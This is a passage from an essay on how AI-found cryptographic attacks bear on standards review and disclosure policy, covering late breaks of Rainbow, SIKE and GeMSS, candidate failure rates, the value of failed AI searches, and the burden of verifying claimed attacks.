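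- The comparison with general attacks excludes progress in those attacks. In 2010, researchers estimated that breaking a lattice scheme of dimension 256 would take about 2^150 operations. A long series of small improvements has since brought the figure far below that, and FrodoKEM uses much larger dimensions as a result.

He adds that a February 2026 paper reports using this structure to slightly reduce the work needed to attack ML-KEM, which would make the original sentence false as well as narrow.

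None of these examples is a practical break of ML-KEM's mathematics, and the losses from general attacks have been gradual enough for designers to respond. The examples do support the more modest point that, in any review, reviewers can accurately describe every attack they considered and still leave users underestimating the risk.

Bernstein wants standards bodies to keep an elliptic-curve scheme alongside the post-quantum one, which he considers a negligible burden. He also wants them to let outsiders examine and correct risk assessments before anyone relies on them, as with other scientific work. He wrote a week before an IETF working group's vote was due to end on using ML-KEM alone in TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. He complained that supporters of the proposal had answered only the minor objections.

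CIRG, which Schneier (2026) describes in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* as a new panel formed to review cryptanalytic results from AI systems, reached a similar position in November after studying such results. Its members expect Anthropic's lattice attack to improve, so they advise users to choose the highest security level each application can support, combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, and design systems so that schemes can be replaced quickly. Their strongest recommendation is that NIST and similar bodies give priority to standardizing more public-key schemes from diverse designs, "even at some cost in efficiency".

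Bernstein and CIRG would probably disagree about which schemes provide the best insurance. CIRG counts Anthropic's failed searches as evidence in favor of unstructured lattices. Bernstein cites FrodoKEM, which uses an unstructured lattice, as a supposedly conservative design that has repeatedly needed to be enlarged and repaired. He wrote before Anthropic's results, which may have changed his opinion.

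The case for insurance depends on three claims: some flaws will get through review however good it becomes, replacing a deployed standard takes years, and schemes that share mathematics can fail together. The third claim implies that two lattice standards protect users less than two standards based on unrelated mathematics would. NIST accepted part of this reasoning when it chose HQC as a backup for ML-KEM. CIRG's advice would take the reasoning further, since NIST turned down Classic McEliece largely because of its size.

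Neither Bernstein nor CIRG resolves the problem that every additional standard needs people to attack it, when NIST's volunteers already neglect some candidates. If NIST doubled the number of approved schemes without increasing the total review effort, each scheme would get about half as much review. Users would have more alternatives but less reason to trust any one of them. More schemes also require more software, and Bernstein finds many of the failures in software.

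Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised that the US National Security Agency (NSA) called for a faster move to post-quantum schemes, because these schemes are all relatively new. CIRG still recommends continuing the transition, because a quantum computer could break the existing systems with far fewer resources than Anthropic's new attack needs.

### Let government see serious breaks first

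HAWK's designers could withdraw their scheme in a day because nobody depended on it, but no one can withdraw a deployed standard that quickly. In the press release that prompted Schneier's post, the NSA says that nearly every part of modern technology depends on cryptography and that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. If someone published a practical break of a deployed standard, attackers could use it on new messages until users replaced the scheme, and on previously recorded messages even after that.

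The NSA is the main US code-breaking agency and also advises on protecting classified systems. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two unnamed sources who say the agency is considering a first look at significant AI findings, security clearances for sensitive research, and limits on what commercial AI users can do. The NSA has not publicly argued for these controls.

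Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the general principle in a podcast on 6 December, calling cryptography "a huge national security issue" and saying he expected the government to set the rules. Ammon News' *OpenAI’s Altman says US government to oversee cryptography* quotes him as saying that the government has correctly claimed the right to decide the order of events, how people verify algorithms, and "who sees what, when". He said he knew of no immediate crisis but expected many models around the world to find serious flaws in current cryptography.

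Much of this view's appeal comes from legitimacy. A company that learns how to defeat the cryptography of banks, hospitals and armies has a power that nobody elected it to hold. It also competes for customers and publicity, which may affect when it wants to publish. A government is, at least in principle, accountable to voters, and it can coordinate repairs across industries that no single company could reach. The NSA also has relevant experience, since Green mentions that AES has withstood substantial unpublished testing by the agency. Secret review has therefore already contributed to confidence in a public standard.

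Of the proposals that Reuters describes, a first look would delay publication but leave researchers free to work, while clearances and limits on models would reduce the number of people who can do the work at all. The danger to old recordings and slow-moving systems is a good reason for delay. It justifies restricting research only if US restrictions would keep foreign attackers from learning of the same flaws for a useful period. Altman's own prediction about models around the world suggests that this period would be short. A supporter of the restrictions could reply that even a few months would let the most sensitive systems switch first.

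Castro (2026) argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that the restrictions would harm the people they are meant to protect, because if researchers cannot look for weaknesses, US consumers, businesses and the government stay exposed to flaws that others may find. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that large companies and independent experts also expect such restrictions to damage national security.

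Under a first-look rule, reviewers, rival teams and NIST would no longer all learn of an attack together on the public mailing list. NIST might have to tell users to abandon a scheme without giving the reason, and cryptographers without clearances could not check the advice. The reported rule concerns significant findings in general, so it could also have applied to HAWK, which protected no one's data. Reuters could not determine how widely the NSA intends to apply its proposals or who would enforce them.

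### Brief independent cryptographers and let them speak

In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), the privacy and security researcher Christopher Soghoian focuses on the people who have to act on a warning. In December 2026, US agencies told organizations to replace older cryptography faster but did not say what the companies had found. Soghoian understands that the cryptographers who know have promised secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak. Other specialists have resorted to guessing. He fears that people will rush to upgrade, which would cost more than a planned upgrade and could take important systems offline.

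He proposes briefing cryptographers and allowing them to talk, and having NIST, rather than the NSA, speak for the government. NIST is responsible for civilian standards, but its one public statement named no algorithms and gave no technical details. NIST expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards, though Soghoian thinks it was referring only to Anthropic's published lattice research. Many cryptographers distrust the NSA, but it has so far given the public more useful technical information than NIST has.

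That distrust comes partly from the NSA's two jobs, protecting US government systems and breaking into other people's communications. A weakness in a widely used standard makes the first job harder and the second easier, so the agency has a reason to keep quiet about some flaws that the public would want repaired. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses the AI companies reported, but concedes that only people with access to classified information can answer.

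The suspicion has some historical support. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device for which government agencies would hold spare keys. Castro recounts how the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious vulnerability in it and the administration eventually dropped the plan. The case of Dual_EC_DRBG, a NIST standard for generating the random numbers from which cryptographic keys are made, was more damaging. In 2013 Edward Snowden leaked documents revealing that the NSA had secretly influenced the standard to weaken it. NIST advised people to stop using it and later withdrew it.

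More than fifty cryptographers responded in January 2014 with an open letter against "the subversion of security technology", according to Nextgov's *Cryptography experts sign open letter against NSA surveillance* (2014). In a history of the affair, Kostyuk and Landau (2022) write that NIST's relationship with academic cryptographers had moved from tension to trust, and they treat Dual_EC_DRBG as a serious failure by NIST. The episode matters for review because NIST depends on volunteers, who have less reason to give their time if they suspect that the government is using the process to preserve weaknesses. Foreign governments with the same suspicion have less reason to adopt the results.

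The case for giving an independent expert access to the evidence does not depend on distrusting the NSA. Users need to know which systems to repair first, and they need some way to judge whether a warning is exaggerated. They cannot judge that if everyone with the evidence works for the government, works for the company that found the flaw, or has promised to say nothing. An independent expert who is free to contradict the government and the company makes their statements more credible, including the reassuring ones.

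CIRG's work on the November lattice results is a small working example. The panel published its own assessment two weeks after Anthropic shared the results. This was an easy case, though, because the attack posed no present threat and the panel could discuss it freely without helping anyone carry it out.

A practical break of a deployed standard would be much harder to discuss. If a credible expert said that a particular standard was broken, attackers would know where to look even without the method, and the news would encourage other people to use their models to attack it. Ducas's point about HAWK, that the last step is often easier once researchers know the goal, also applies here. Those who want free discussion therefore need to explain what a briefed cryptographer may say, and when.

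### Where the views overlap

Anthropic holds more than one of these views. It defends open review, but it gave US government and industry partners advance copies of its July papers. When it announced the papers, it asked how researchers should respond if a model found a flaw with immediate real-world effects, and said the answer would need input from academia, government and industry. By December the question was no longer hypothetical, and Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they were consulting closely with the government on what to disclose and when.

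Like the NSA, Goldwasser welcomes closer coordination between AI laboratories, security agencies and cryptographers, and she accepts caution in disclosing threats to deployed systems. But she rejects the NSA's position that research should slow down. She also favors key sizes that allow for future progress by AI, which is close to CIRG's advice. CIRG welcomes attacks from AI laboratories, provided that the laboratories disclose them responsibly. Soghoian wants the government to share more, but he agrees with Goldwasser and Castro that laboratories should keep working. He calls it unwise to tell them to stop, and thinks it would not work.

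The views also conflict less when candidate standards are considered separately from deployed ones. Anthropic bases its argument on HAWK, a candidate, while Altman and the NSA are mainly concerned with systems already in use. A standards body could publish attacks on candidates immediately and delay publishing attacks on deployed standards, which is roughly what researchers already do.

This compromise has limits, because attacks on candidates and attacks on deployed standards use the same models and much of the same mathematics. An attack on a candidate may also apply to a deployed standard that uses related mathematics, although the HAWK attack did not. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are restricting their customers' ability to find weaknesses in widely used cryptography. If those restrictions also block work on candidates, the open competition will lose some of the attackers it needs.

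### The questions that divide them

Five questions account for most of the remaining disagreement. Some are mainly about facts and others mainly about values.

1. **Does surviving years of review still show that a scheme is strong?** Supporters of the open competition expect schemes that survive attacks by AI to deserve more trust than schemes that survived only human ones. Bernstein and CIRG doubt that any record of survival is good enough to rely on alone. This is a question of fact. If models kept finding serious flaws in old and heavily studied schemes, the case for insurance would become much stronger.

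2. **Can checking keep pace with discovery?** More attackers improve a review only if someone can tell real attacks from convincing mistakes. Green and Anthropic both think that human checking is becoming the bottleneck. Secrecy would make it worse by reducing the number of people who can check, which is a cost that supporters of government control have to count.

3. **Who can afford to attack the candidates?** The open competition needs someone to attack every serious candidate, and the HAWK result cost more than most volunteers could spend. Part of this is a factual question about prices. The rest is about who ought to pay and whether standards bodies should depend on companies that choose their own targets.

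4. **When should a break be kept quiet, and who should decide?** The factual part is how soon someone else would find the same flaw, since secrecy gains little if the answer is a few weeks. The other part is about trust. Altman would leave the decision to the government, whereas Soghoian wants people outside it to know enough to challenge what it says.

5. **How much efficiency should standards give up for insurance?** The answer depends on how likely a standard is to fail and on whether its backup would fail with it. But two people who agreed on those probabilities could still disagree about how much slower or larger everyone's cryptography should be to guard against a failure that may never happen.

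## Does surviving years of review still show that a scheme is strong?

Long before AI models could find attacks like the one on HAWK, people were breaking candidate schemes that had seemed safe for years. In 2022, late in NIST's post-quantum competition, they broke Rainbow, one of three finalists for signatures, and SIKE, which had just advanced to the fourth round for key establishment. A third scheme, GeMSS, had lost much of its claimed security a little earlier.

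### Three candidates that fell late

| | Rainbow | SIKE | GeMSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| First proposed | 2005 | 2011 | 2017, from a 1996 design |
| Stage reached | third round, finalist | fourth round | third round, alternate |
| Published attack | 53 hours on a laptop | 62 minutes on one processor core | estimated cost well below the claimed level |
| What reviewers had missed | a simple way to expose part of the private key | the relevance of a 1997 theorem | two added protections did little |

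Rainbow's public key is a large set of quadratic equations. A signature is valid if it solves them, which anyone can check, and the private key is a hidden structure that makes solutions easy to find. Researchers attacked the scheme and its predecessors vigorously in the early 2000s, but *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* says that after 2008 the cryptanalysis "seemed to have stabilized".

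Cryptanalysis resumed when Rainbow entered NIST's competition. During the second round, one group greatly sped up a known attack and another showed that a different attack needed less computation than people had thought, so the designers enlarged the scheme slightly. In the third round, Beullens cut the estimated work of attacking the smallest version by a factor of about a million. The designers argued that Rainbow still met NIST's requirements.

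His next attack, in 2022, ended that argument. It lowered the estimated work to break the smallest second-round version from 2^123 operations to 2^61, and a standard laptop could recover the private key in 53 hours on average. Breaking the third-round replacement would take about 256 times as much work, or roughly a year and a half on the same laptop. The attack reduced the work for each of the larger third-round versions by another factor of about a million, but breaking them remained far from practical. It relies on what Beullens calls a "simple observation" about how the equations' outputs change when their inputs shift, which reviewers had missed for 17 years.

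SIKE failed with much less warning. In SIDH, the protocol at its core, two people each take a secret walk through a huge network of elliptic curves and publish where they finish. To reach a shared secret, each must also publish extra points that carry information about the walk. Castryck and Decru (2023) note in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* that NIST advanced SIKE on 5 July 2022. On 30 July they published a way to retrace the walk using the extra points.

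The attack broke the smallest version of SIKE in 62 minutes. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, reports times of about 2, 8 and 20 hours for the three larger versions, so choosing a higher security level would have delayed the attack by less than a day. Another expert soon cut the time for the smallest version to ten minutes.

Reviewers had already been examining the extra points that the successful attack used. Sutherland writes that these points had "always been a concern". In a comment reproduced in Packet Storm's *Post Quantum Encryption Contender Is Taken Out By Single Core PC*, the mathematician Steven Galbraith lists several earlier attacks that used them in special circumstances. But nobody had found a way to use them against the scheme as it was meant to be used.

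Thomas Decru was not looking for an attack either. According to Quanta Magazine's *‘Post-Quantum’ Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop*, he wanted to generalize SIDH to improve another kind of cryptography. That failed, but it gave him an idea for an attack. He and Wouter Castryck searched the literature and found Ernst Kani's 1997 theorem about surfaces formed by combining two elliptic curves. Once they saw that it applied, Castryck said, the attack took "one or two days". They also used tools that three other mathematicians had devised in 2000. The mathematics they needed was therefore more than ten years old when SIKE's inventors proposed their protocol.

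Kani's theorem came from pure mathematics, which most people who review cryptographic schemes had little reason to search. But at least one expert, Kristin Lauter, had both helped to develop this branch of cryptography and worked on the surfaces. She told Quanta Magazine "shame on me for not thinking about it". Evidently, even an expert who knew the relevant mathematics could fail to connect it to SIKE.

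GeMSS, like Rainbow, relied on quadratic equations. Its designers started with a 1996 scheme and added two modifications to block known attacks. In 2020, researchers published an attack showing that neither modification helped much. Larger parameters could have restored some of the lost security, but GeMSS already signed slowly and had very large public keys.

Christopher Peikert, a cryptographer quoted in StatNano (2022), says serious attacks usually come soon after a scheme appears, build up through a series of results, or weaken the scheme without destroying it. The attacks on Rainbow roughly fit the second pattern. The attack on SIKE fits none of them, because it broke the scheme completely after 11 or 12 years in which attackers had made essentially no progress.

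### How often candidates fail

Three examples are too few to give a failure rate. Bernstein estimated one in a 2023 paper on quantifying the risks of cryptographic selection processes. He counted how many of the 69 schemes that entered NIST's post-quantum competition had fallen short of their required security, judging by attacks published since. He repeated the count for the schemes still unbroken when the first round ended, and for those NIST chose for the second round.

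| Group | Known to have failed by late 2023 |
|---|---|
| All 69 entrants | 48% |
| The 48 unbroken at the end of round one | 25% |
| Those NIST selected for round two | 36% |

Surviving the first round was some evidence of strength, since survivors failed at about half the rate of the whole field. Even so, one survivor in four failed within the next five years. Bernstein warns that the true rates could be much higher, because he could count only the failures that people had found and published.

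Oddly, NIST's selections did worse than the unbroken schemes as a group. NIST may have favored efficient schemes with thin safety margins. Alternatively, attackers may have concentrated on the schemes still in the running. In that case the 25% is probably too low, since some of the discarded schemes would have flaws that nobody has looked for. AI models found such a flaw in SpoC, a scheme from another competition, years after NIST had eliminated it.

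Counting failures this way treats SIKE the same as a scheme that narrowly misses its target and might be repaired with slightly larger keys. Related schemes also tend to fail together, so 69 entrants give less information than 69 unrelated ones would. If only a published practical break counts as failure, about 26% of the schemes in CryptanalysisBench had failed. But that benchmark consists mostly of losing entries, so this figure too describes entrants more than standards.

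The most important objection is that NIST admitted entrants without judging their strength, while users care about the schemes it finally approves. Nobody has published a practical break of any of the four schemes NIST selected in 2022, which is encouraging but weak evidence. If four unrelated schemes each had a one-in-four chance of failing, all four would still survive about 32% of the time, and these four are not all unrelated, since three are lattice schemes. The failure rate of approved post-quantum standards is unknown, and the number of candidates broken is at best a rough guide to it.

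### When a clean record misleads

Before it was broken, SIKE had one of the cleanest security records in the competition. In 2020 Bernstein named three second-round schemes that he thought had lost no security since the competition began: Classic McEliece, SPHINCS+ (now standardized as SLH-DSA) and SIKE, which he said scared him "for being too new".

Costello, in *The Case for SIKE*, argued in 2021 that this was the wrong worry. A member of the SIKE team, Costello proposed judging a hard problem by how long people had gone without improving the best attack, rather than by its age. By that measure SIKE had done better in its first decade than the famous problems of public-key cryptography:

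- **Discrete logarithms.** Diffie and Hellman relied on this problem in 1976. Three years later a much faster method made their suggested sizes breakable with the computers of the day.
- **Factoring.** RSA's inventors thought in 1978 that numbers of 266 bits gave moderate security. Three major new factoring methods followed within ten years.
- **McEliece.** The original 1978 version aimed for a security level of 2^64. An attack in 1988 removed a factor of about 2,000.
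- **NTRU.** The inventors of this lattice scheme presented it in 1996 and had to enlarge it before they published the paper in 1998.
- **Elliptic curves.** One of the first papers gave an example curve of a type that researchers later found to be weak.

Meanwhile, estimates of SIKE's strength had gone up. Researchers pointed out that the best known attack would need more storage than exists on Earth, so the designers reduced the key sizes. Costello concluded that SIKE's problem had started out better than any other he could think of. A year later, SIKE was broken. Cryptographers still consider the five older problems hard for ordinary computers, given large enough sizes and well-chosen parameters.

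The comparison suggests that partial losses are often a by-product of serious work, since people who slightly reduce a scheme's security have usually learned a lot about its structure. Much of the work on SIKE that Costello describes instead went into three separate analyses of the computing resources needed for the same general-purpose search method, which doesn't use SIKE's structure. These analyses took skill and effort but were unlikely to reveal a completely different kind of attack. Costello also guessed that far more people could explain the main lattice problem than could explain SIKE's, and considered this a more serious obstacle to adoption than SIKE's age.

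Surviving early partial attacks doesn't show that a scheme is strong either. They show that people have worked on it, but not that they have found every attack. Rainbow lost security in several steps and then failed completely. The five problems on the list are famous partly because they lasted. Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published another celebrated public-key scheme in 1978, but Adi Shamir broke it four years later.

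### Schemes that have lasted

Elliptic-curve cryptography has one of the best long records. Victor Miller and Neal Koblitz proposed it independently in the mid-1980s, and Miller argued then that methods that had weakened older schemes were unlikely to work on elliptic curves. Bernstein (2025) judges in *Is elliptic-curve cryptography safe?* that it has kept its security level much better than the alternatives. Researchers have broken some special types of curve, but the best attacks by ordinary computers on well-chosen curves have remained essentially the same. Most cryptographic applications now use elliptic curves, so generations of attackers have had a strong motive to break them.

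RSA has lasted in a weaker sense, because the key size first suggested for it is no longer safe. Its inventors suggested 664-bit numbers to allow for future progress in factoring, and researchers have since factored a 768-bit number. RSA remains in use because the attacks improved slowly enough for users to move to larger keys.

Beullens wrote in 2022 that UOV, the 1999 signature scheme on which Rainbow was based, had also withstood all cryptanalysis when its parameters were properly chosen. *NIST Narrows the Field* (2026) reports that in early 2025 a new method, the wedge attack, brought three of UOV's four proposed versions below their security targets, and that another attack then weakened the same three further. The attacks did not break the basic construction, and changing the number system appears to restore what was lost, but cryptographers had overestimated the security of a 26-year-old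 scheme until someone tried a new approach.

Attacks on lattice schemes are still improving too. Bernstein's June 2026 post on the cr.yp.to blog cites two general speedups from late 2025, each claimed to remove a few bits of security. He also cites Craig Gentry's 2009 lattice scheme for computing on encrypted data. More than 14,000 papers have cited Gentry's work, yet a large quantum computer could break the scheme in its standard form. Citation counts are evidently a poor measure of how thoroughly people have tried to break a scheme.

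These records cover only public attacks. Anthropic and OpenAI have not said which algorithms their undisclosed findings concern, so nobody outside the two companies can tell which records are still accurate.

A long record of review is also weaker evidence of strength when the attackers change. RSA was 17 years old in 1994, when Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could break it. The rise of AI is a less drastic change, but it undermines the assumption that attackers are like reviewers. When both were similar people with similar tools, a flaw that ten years of public review had missed would probably escape most attackers for a while too. A scheme that only people have reviewed no longer has that protection if attackers search with AI.

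### How much a failed AI search should reassure

Suppose, as an invented example, that 30% of new schemes have a serious hidden flaw and that human review misses half of these flaws. Out of 1,000 schemes, 300 are flawed, and reviewers catch 150 of them. Of the 850 schemes that survive review, 150, or about 18%, are still flawed.

An AI system then searches all the survivors:

| Share of the remaining flaws that AI finds | Flawed schemes left | All schemes left | Chance that a survivor is flawed |
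|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30 | 730 | 4% |
| 50% | 75 | 775 | 10% |
| 20% | 120 | 820 | 15% |

Depending on the search, a scheme's survival can be strong evidence that it is secure or can add almost nothing to what users already knew. The strength of the evidence depends on the search's detection rate (the chance that it finds an attack if one exists), which nobody has measured.

The important measure is the share of flaws that AI finds among those human reviewers missed. A high score on the known breaks in CryptanalysisBench is a poor estimate of this share, because flaws that people have already found are probably easier to find. The models tested on the benchmark also found two new design flaws, but the share can't be calculated from these because nobody knows how many others the models missed.

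If AI models keep finding serious flaws in schemes that passed human review, reviewers must be missing more than anyone assumed, and passing that review is weaker evidence that a scheme is strong. Suppose reviewers in the example missed a flaw 70% of the time instead of half the time. The chance of a flaw after human review alone would then be 23%. An attack that AI finds on one candidate is therefore a reason to be somewhat less confident in others that only people have reviewed, even if the attack doesn't apply to them.

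Repeating a search may add very little. A second search that also found nothing would lower the chance of a flaw from 4% to under 1% if it could catch 80% of the flaws the first missed, but would leave the chance at 4% if it had the same blind spots. Two runs of the same model probably fall between these cases, and so may two models trained on much the same papers.

### Measuring effort and variety instead of years

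Rainbow's quiet decade and SIKE's clean record both support the proposal to judge review by the work people have done. NIST already does this informally. In May 2026 it dropped the signature scheme PERK. The problem underlying PERK is about 30 years old, but *NIST Narrows the Field* calls its cryptanalytic literature relatively sparse. NIST kept SDitH, which relies on a problem that researchers have studied extensively since the 1970s.

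NIST could make this explicit by recording, for each candidate, who had attacked which version, by what methods, for how long and with how much computing. Such a record would have shown that Rainbow received far less attention after 2008 than its age implied. NIST could also use it to spot neglected schemes in time to act. The record would depend on people reporting searches that found nothing, which they rarely do now.

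The total effort spent attacking a scheme can still be a misleading measure of its strength if most of it goes into one approach, as the repeated estimates of the computation needed to break SIKE illustrate. The variety of approaches tried is probably a better measure, but it is hard to specify in advance. In 2018, no sensible checklist of ways to attack SIKE would have included a 1997 theorem about surfaces. Thomas Prest, a cryptographer at the startup PQShield, told Quanta Magazine that the hard part is "to identify the right new perspective". NIST could at least ask whether anyone outside a scheme's specialty had tried to break it.

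AI could be especially useful here because models are trained on text from far more fields than any reviewer has read. The agents that attacked HAWK began with a long literature review, and Castryck and Decru also found Kani's theorem through a literature search. But Decru already had an idea for an attack when he started searching, and nobody knows whether a model could have made the connection without such an idea.

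### Requiring an AI attack before each round

A compulsory AI attack would give even the candidates that volunteers neglect at least one serious search for weaknesses before the next round. It could also help with schemes that change significantly during a round, which Liu particularly mentioned when NIST appealed for more cryptanalysis in December 2025. An AI system could examine each new version within days, whereas volunteers may not have time to start again.

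Such a rule would work better for rejecting schemes than for approving them. A confirmed attack is evidence against a scheme whatever the model's detection rate, but a failed search is little evidence of strength until that rate is known. For example, a standards body that relied on a test like CryptanalysisBench would have passed SIKE, which none of the models broke. Vendors could well advertise a pass as proof of safety.

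The official search would also become less informative as designers adapted to it. A sensible team would run the same model before submitting and fix whatever it found. This would be worth encouraging because it would improve the schemes, but NIST would then learn almost nothing by running that model again. To learn more, it would need a stronger model, a much longer search, or experts who could direct the model toward ideas the designers had not tried.

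### Shorter rounds or minimum times

If AI can do a year of cryptanalysis in a week, NIST could in principle shorten its review rounds. In the thread under NIST's announcement of the third round, Mattsson welcomed the smaller field of candidates partly because 2035, the proposed cutoff for RSA, is only nine years away.

The first competition shows the risk of simply cutting the review time. If NIST had allowed half as long for public attacks, it would have chosen schemes in early 2020, before anyone had published the attacks that ruled out Rainbow, SIKE and GeMSS. Rainbow in particular might now be a standard.

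During those extra years, the attack on SIKE depended on someone noticing a connection between existing results, and once someone did, the rest took a couple of days. AI might shorten that kind of delay. In Rainbow's last years, researchers published a chain of papers, each building on the one before, and a model that could produce each step in days might shorten that process too.

Other attacks cannot be found until someone invents the methods they need. The attack on HAWK used an algorithm published in 2023, and the wedge attack on UOV appeared only in 2025. AI may speed up the invention of such methods, but nobody knows by how much, and a search of existing ideas will miss them. Improvements in the models are a new reason to wait, since a scheme that survives the best model of 2026 may still fall to a stronger one in 2028. A minimum review time would let NIST repeat the search with stronger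 models before it commits to a scheme.

A minimum review period should start from a scheme's last substantial change. SNOVA has been public since 2023, but according to *NIST Narrows the Field*, NIST still does not think it has "reached a stable form". Counting from the submission deadline would credit SNOVA with years that people spent attacking versions its designers have since abandoned.

On present evidence, keeping a minimum review period and repeatedly attacking the candidates with AI during it looks safer than shortening the rounds. Waiting also does less harm than it did in the first competition, when users had no post-quantum standards, because the remaining signature candidates are mostly additions or backups to existing ones. But if someone seriously weakened the lattice standards, users would need the backups quickly and might have to accept less review.

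### Testing models on old breaks

The most useful missing evidence is a measurement of how often AI finds flaws that human reviewers overlooked. Researchers could estimate this by giving a model the SIKE specification from early July 2022, along with the literature available then, and checking whether the model finds the attack that later broke it. They could do the same with Rainbow, GeMSS and other schemes that failed late in review.

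This test is hard to run because the model must not have been trained on the answer. Models trained only on text from before July 2022 are much weaker than current ones, whose training data probably describes the SIKE attack many times. Researchers would have to train a modern model on data without the attack paper or anything derived from it, including later papers, lecture notes, software and news stories. They would have to leave in Kani's theorem and the earlier work on the extra points, because reviewers could have read those. They would also need to block internet access during the test. Only a few companies could afford to train a frontier model for this test, though a smaller model might give a useful lower bound.

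Newly found attacks make an easier test possible. Before publishing an attack, its finder could have several existing models search the same scheme, since none of them could have seen the answer. Fluri and colleagues did something similar with the AIMer signature scheme, though only after the attack was public. If researchers did this routinely, they would slowly build up a fair sample. They could also create as many tests as they liked by planting flaws in otherwise sound schemes, but people tend to plant the kinds of flaw they already understand.

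A small sample would leave a lot of doubt. If a model found eight of ten overlooked flaws, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. In the invented example above, the chance that a surviving scheme was flawed would be between about 0.5% and 11%. With 40 successes out of 50, that range would narrow to roughly 2% to 7%. But the post-quantum competition has produced only a handful of late, complete breaks like SIKE's.

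Comparing separate searches could help to estimate how many flaws remain. In another invented example, two teams search the same group of schemes. The first finds ten flaws and the second finds eight, with four in common. The first team found half of the second team's flaws, so it may have found about half of all the flaws, which would mean 20 in total. Together the teams found 14, so about six would remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way.

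The method assumes that the searches are independent, but in cryptanalysis they seldom are. *A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* reports an independent discovery of the attack on SIKE, but one of the discoverers had been working with Castryck and Decru on a related project. Models trained on the same literature would likewise tend to find the same flaws, which would make the estimate of remaining flaws too low.

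If the results showed that models regularly find attacks like those on SIKE and Rainbow without having seen them, NIST would have good grounds to shorten its rounds and to treat a failed AI search as serious evidence that a scheme is strong. If the models found mainly textbook weaknesses, AI attacks would still be a good way to remove poor candidates early, but the remaining schemes would need about as many years of human review as before.

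## Can checking keep pace with discovery?

Reviewers can check some claimed attacks in an afternoon, but others take specialists weeks. Anthropic compares the problem with software security, where models already find bugs faster than people can confirm and fix them.

### Attacks that run and attacks that don't

An attack that runs from start to finish is the easiest kind to check. A tester generates a new key, keeps the private part secret and gives the attacking program only what a real attacker would have. If the program returns the right 128-bit key, it almost certainly didn't do so by luck. The tester doesn't need to see or understand the method.

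One success doesn't show how often the attack works, so the tester should repeat it with more keys. If the attack recovers 20 keys out of 20, its true success rate is probably at least 86%. Anthropic's attack on 13 rounds of the cipher LEA needs this kind of test because some keys are harder to recover than others. The tester must also make sure the attack program can't get the secret any other way, which is why CryptanalysisBench keeps its secrets in a separate program.

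Many important attacks need too much computation to run, at least against the full scheme, so reviewers have to rely partly or wholly on argument.

| Kind of attack | Example | What a tester can run | What still needs an argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs against the full scheme | SIKE, 2022 | the whole attack, in about an hour | very little |
| Runs against a smaller version | HAWK, 2026 | the whole attack on the practice size, in under four hours | the cost at the proposed sizes |
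| Too costly to run | seven-round AES, 2026 | separate parts, and an attack on a miniature cipher | that the parts fit together, and the total cost |
| Needs a computer nobody has | Anthropic's lattice attack, 2026 | nothing at a realistic size | the whole method and its cost |

Mythos Preview took a week to find the attack on seven-round AES. Two researchers at Anthropic then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Altogether, the company's researchers spent several hundred hours learning the relevant cryptography, checking the result and writing the paper. They were not cryptographers, and specialists would probably have been quicker.

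Even so, two people working for four weeks put in eight weeks of skilled labor to check one week of the model's work. If AI systems produced one such claim a week, keeping up at that speed would take eight full-time reviewers. NIST's latest report on the signature competition has sixteen authors, who could check two of these claims a week if they did nothing else.

The undisclosed weaknesses that Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI reported in December are even harder to check. If either company has an attack it can run, it could prove this to an independent cryptographer without explaining how the attack works. The cryptographer would generate new key pairs, give the company the public keys and check whether it could return the private ones. This would reveal which scheme was affected. No such test exists for an attack that requires too much computation to run.

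### The false alarm of April 2024

Reviewers faced the hardest kind of claim to check two years before AI models began producing such claims. On 10 April 2024, Chen's *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (2024) announced an efficient quantum algorithm for certain versions of learning with errors, the problem of recovering a secret from many equations that are each slightly wrong. ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on structured forms of this problem. The algorithm did not quite extend to the versions they use, but Aaronson warned in *That IACR preprint* (2024) that if it was correct, one further improvement might be enough to break the main lattice schemes.

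No existing quantum computer could run Chen's algorithm. Schneier (2024), in *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique*, advised suspicion of claims about the speed of such algorithms until someone could code and test them. In the meantime, reviewers had to read the proof, which had nine stages and used several tools new to the subject. A week after Chen posted it, none of the specialists Aaronson had asked was ready to judge it.

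Many people worked on the consequences instead. In a thread that D P (2024) started on pqc-forum the day the paper appeared, one member compared Chen's conditions with the numbers in Dilithium, the scheme that became ML-DSA, and asked whether Dilithium was in serious danger. About three hours later, another member replied that Chen's actual condition was stricter and that Dilithium did not meet it. Divesh Aggarwal, who works on lattices at the National University of Singapore, thought the discussion was premature and wrote that "the most important thing is to check for correctness".

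The cryptographer Nigel Smart posted *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE* on 15 April and updated it on each of the next four days. Smart first concluded that the algorithm would not apply to ML-KEM or ML-DSA as proposed, but would apply to BGV, a lattice scheme for computing on encrypted data. Two days later, after reading the attack paper more closely and corresponding with Chen, Smart ruled out BGV as well.

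On 18 April, eight days after the claim appeared, Chen added a note that step 9 "contains a bug, which I don't know how to fix". Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick had each found the bug independently that day.

Nobody recorded how much time reviewers spent on the paper. One researcher set up an online chat server for people reading it, expecting about 40 members, and 400 joined within two days. If each spent ten hours on the paper, they used 4,000 hours, or more than two years of one person's full-time work. Some of the effort also went into checking a mistaken objection. According to a comment on Aaronson's post, another researcher published a note alleging a different error, and Chen replied that it was not a problem.

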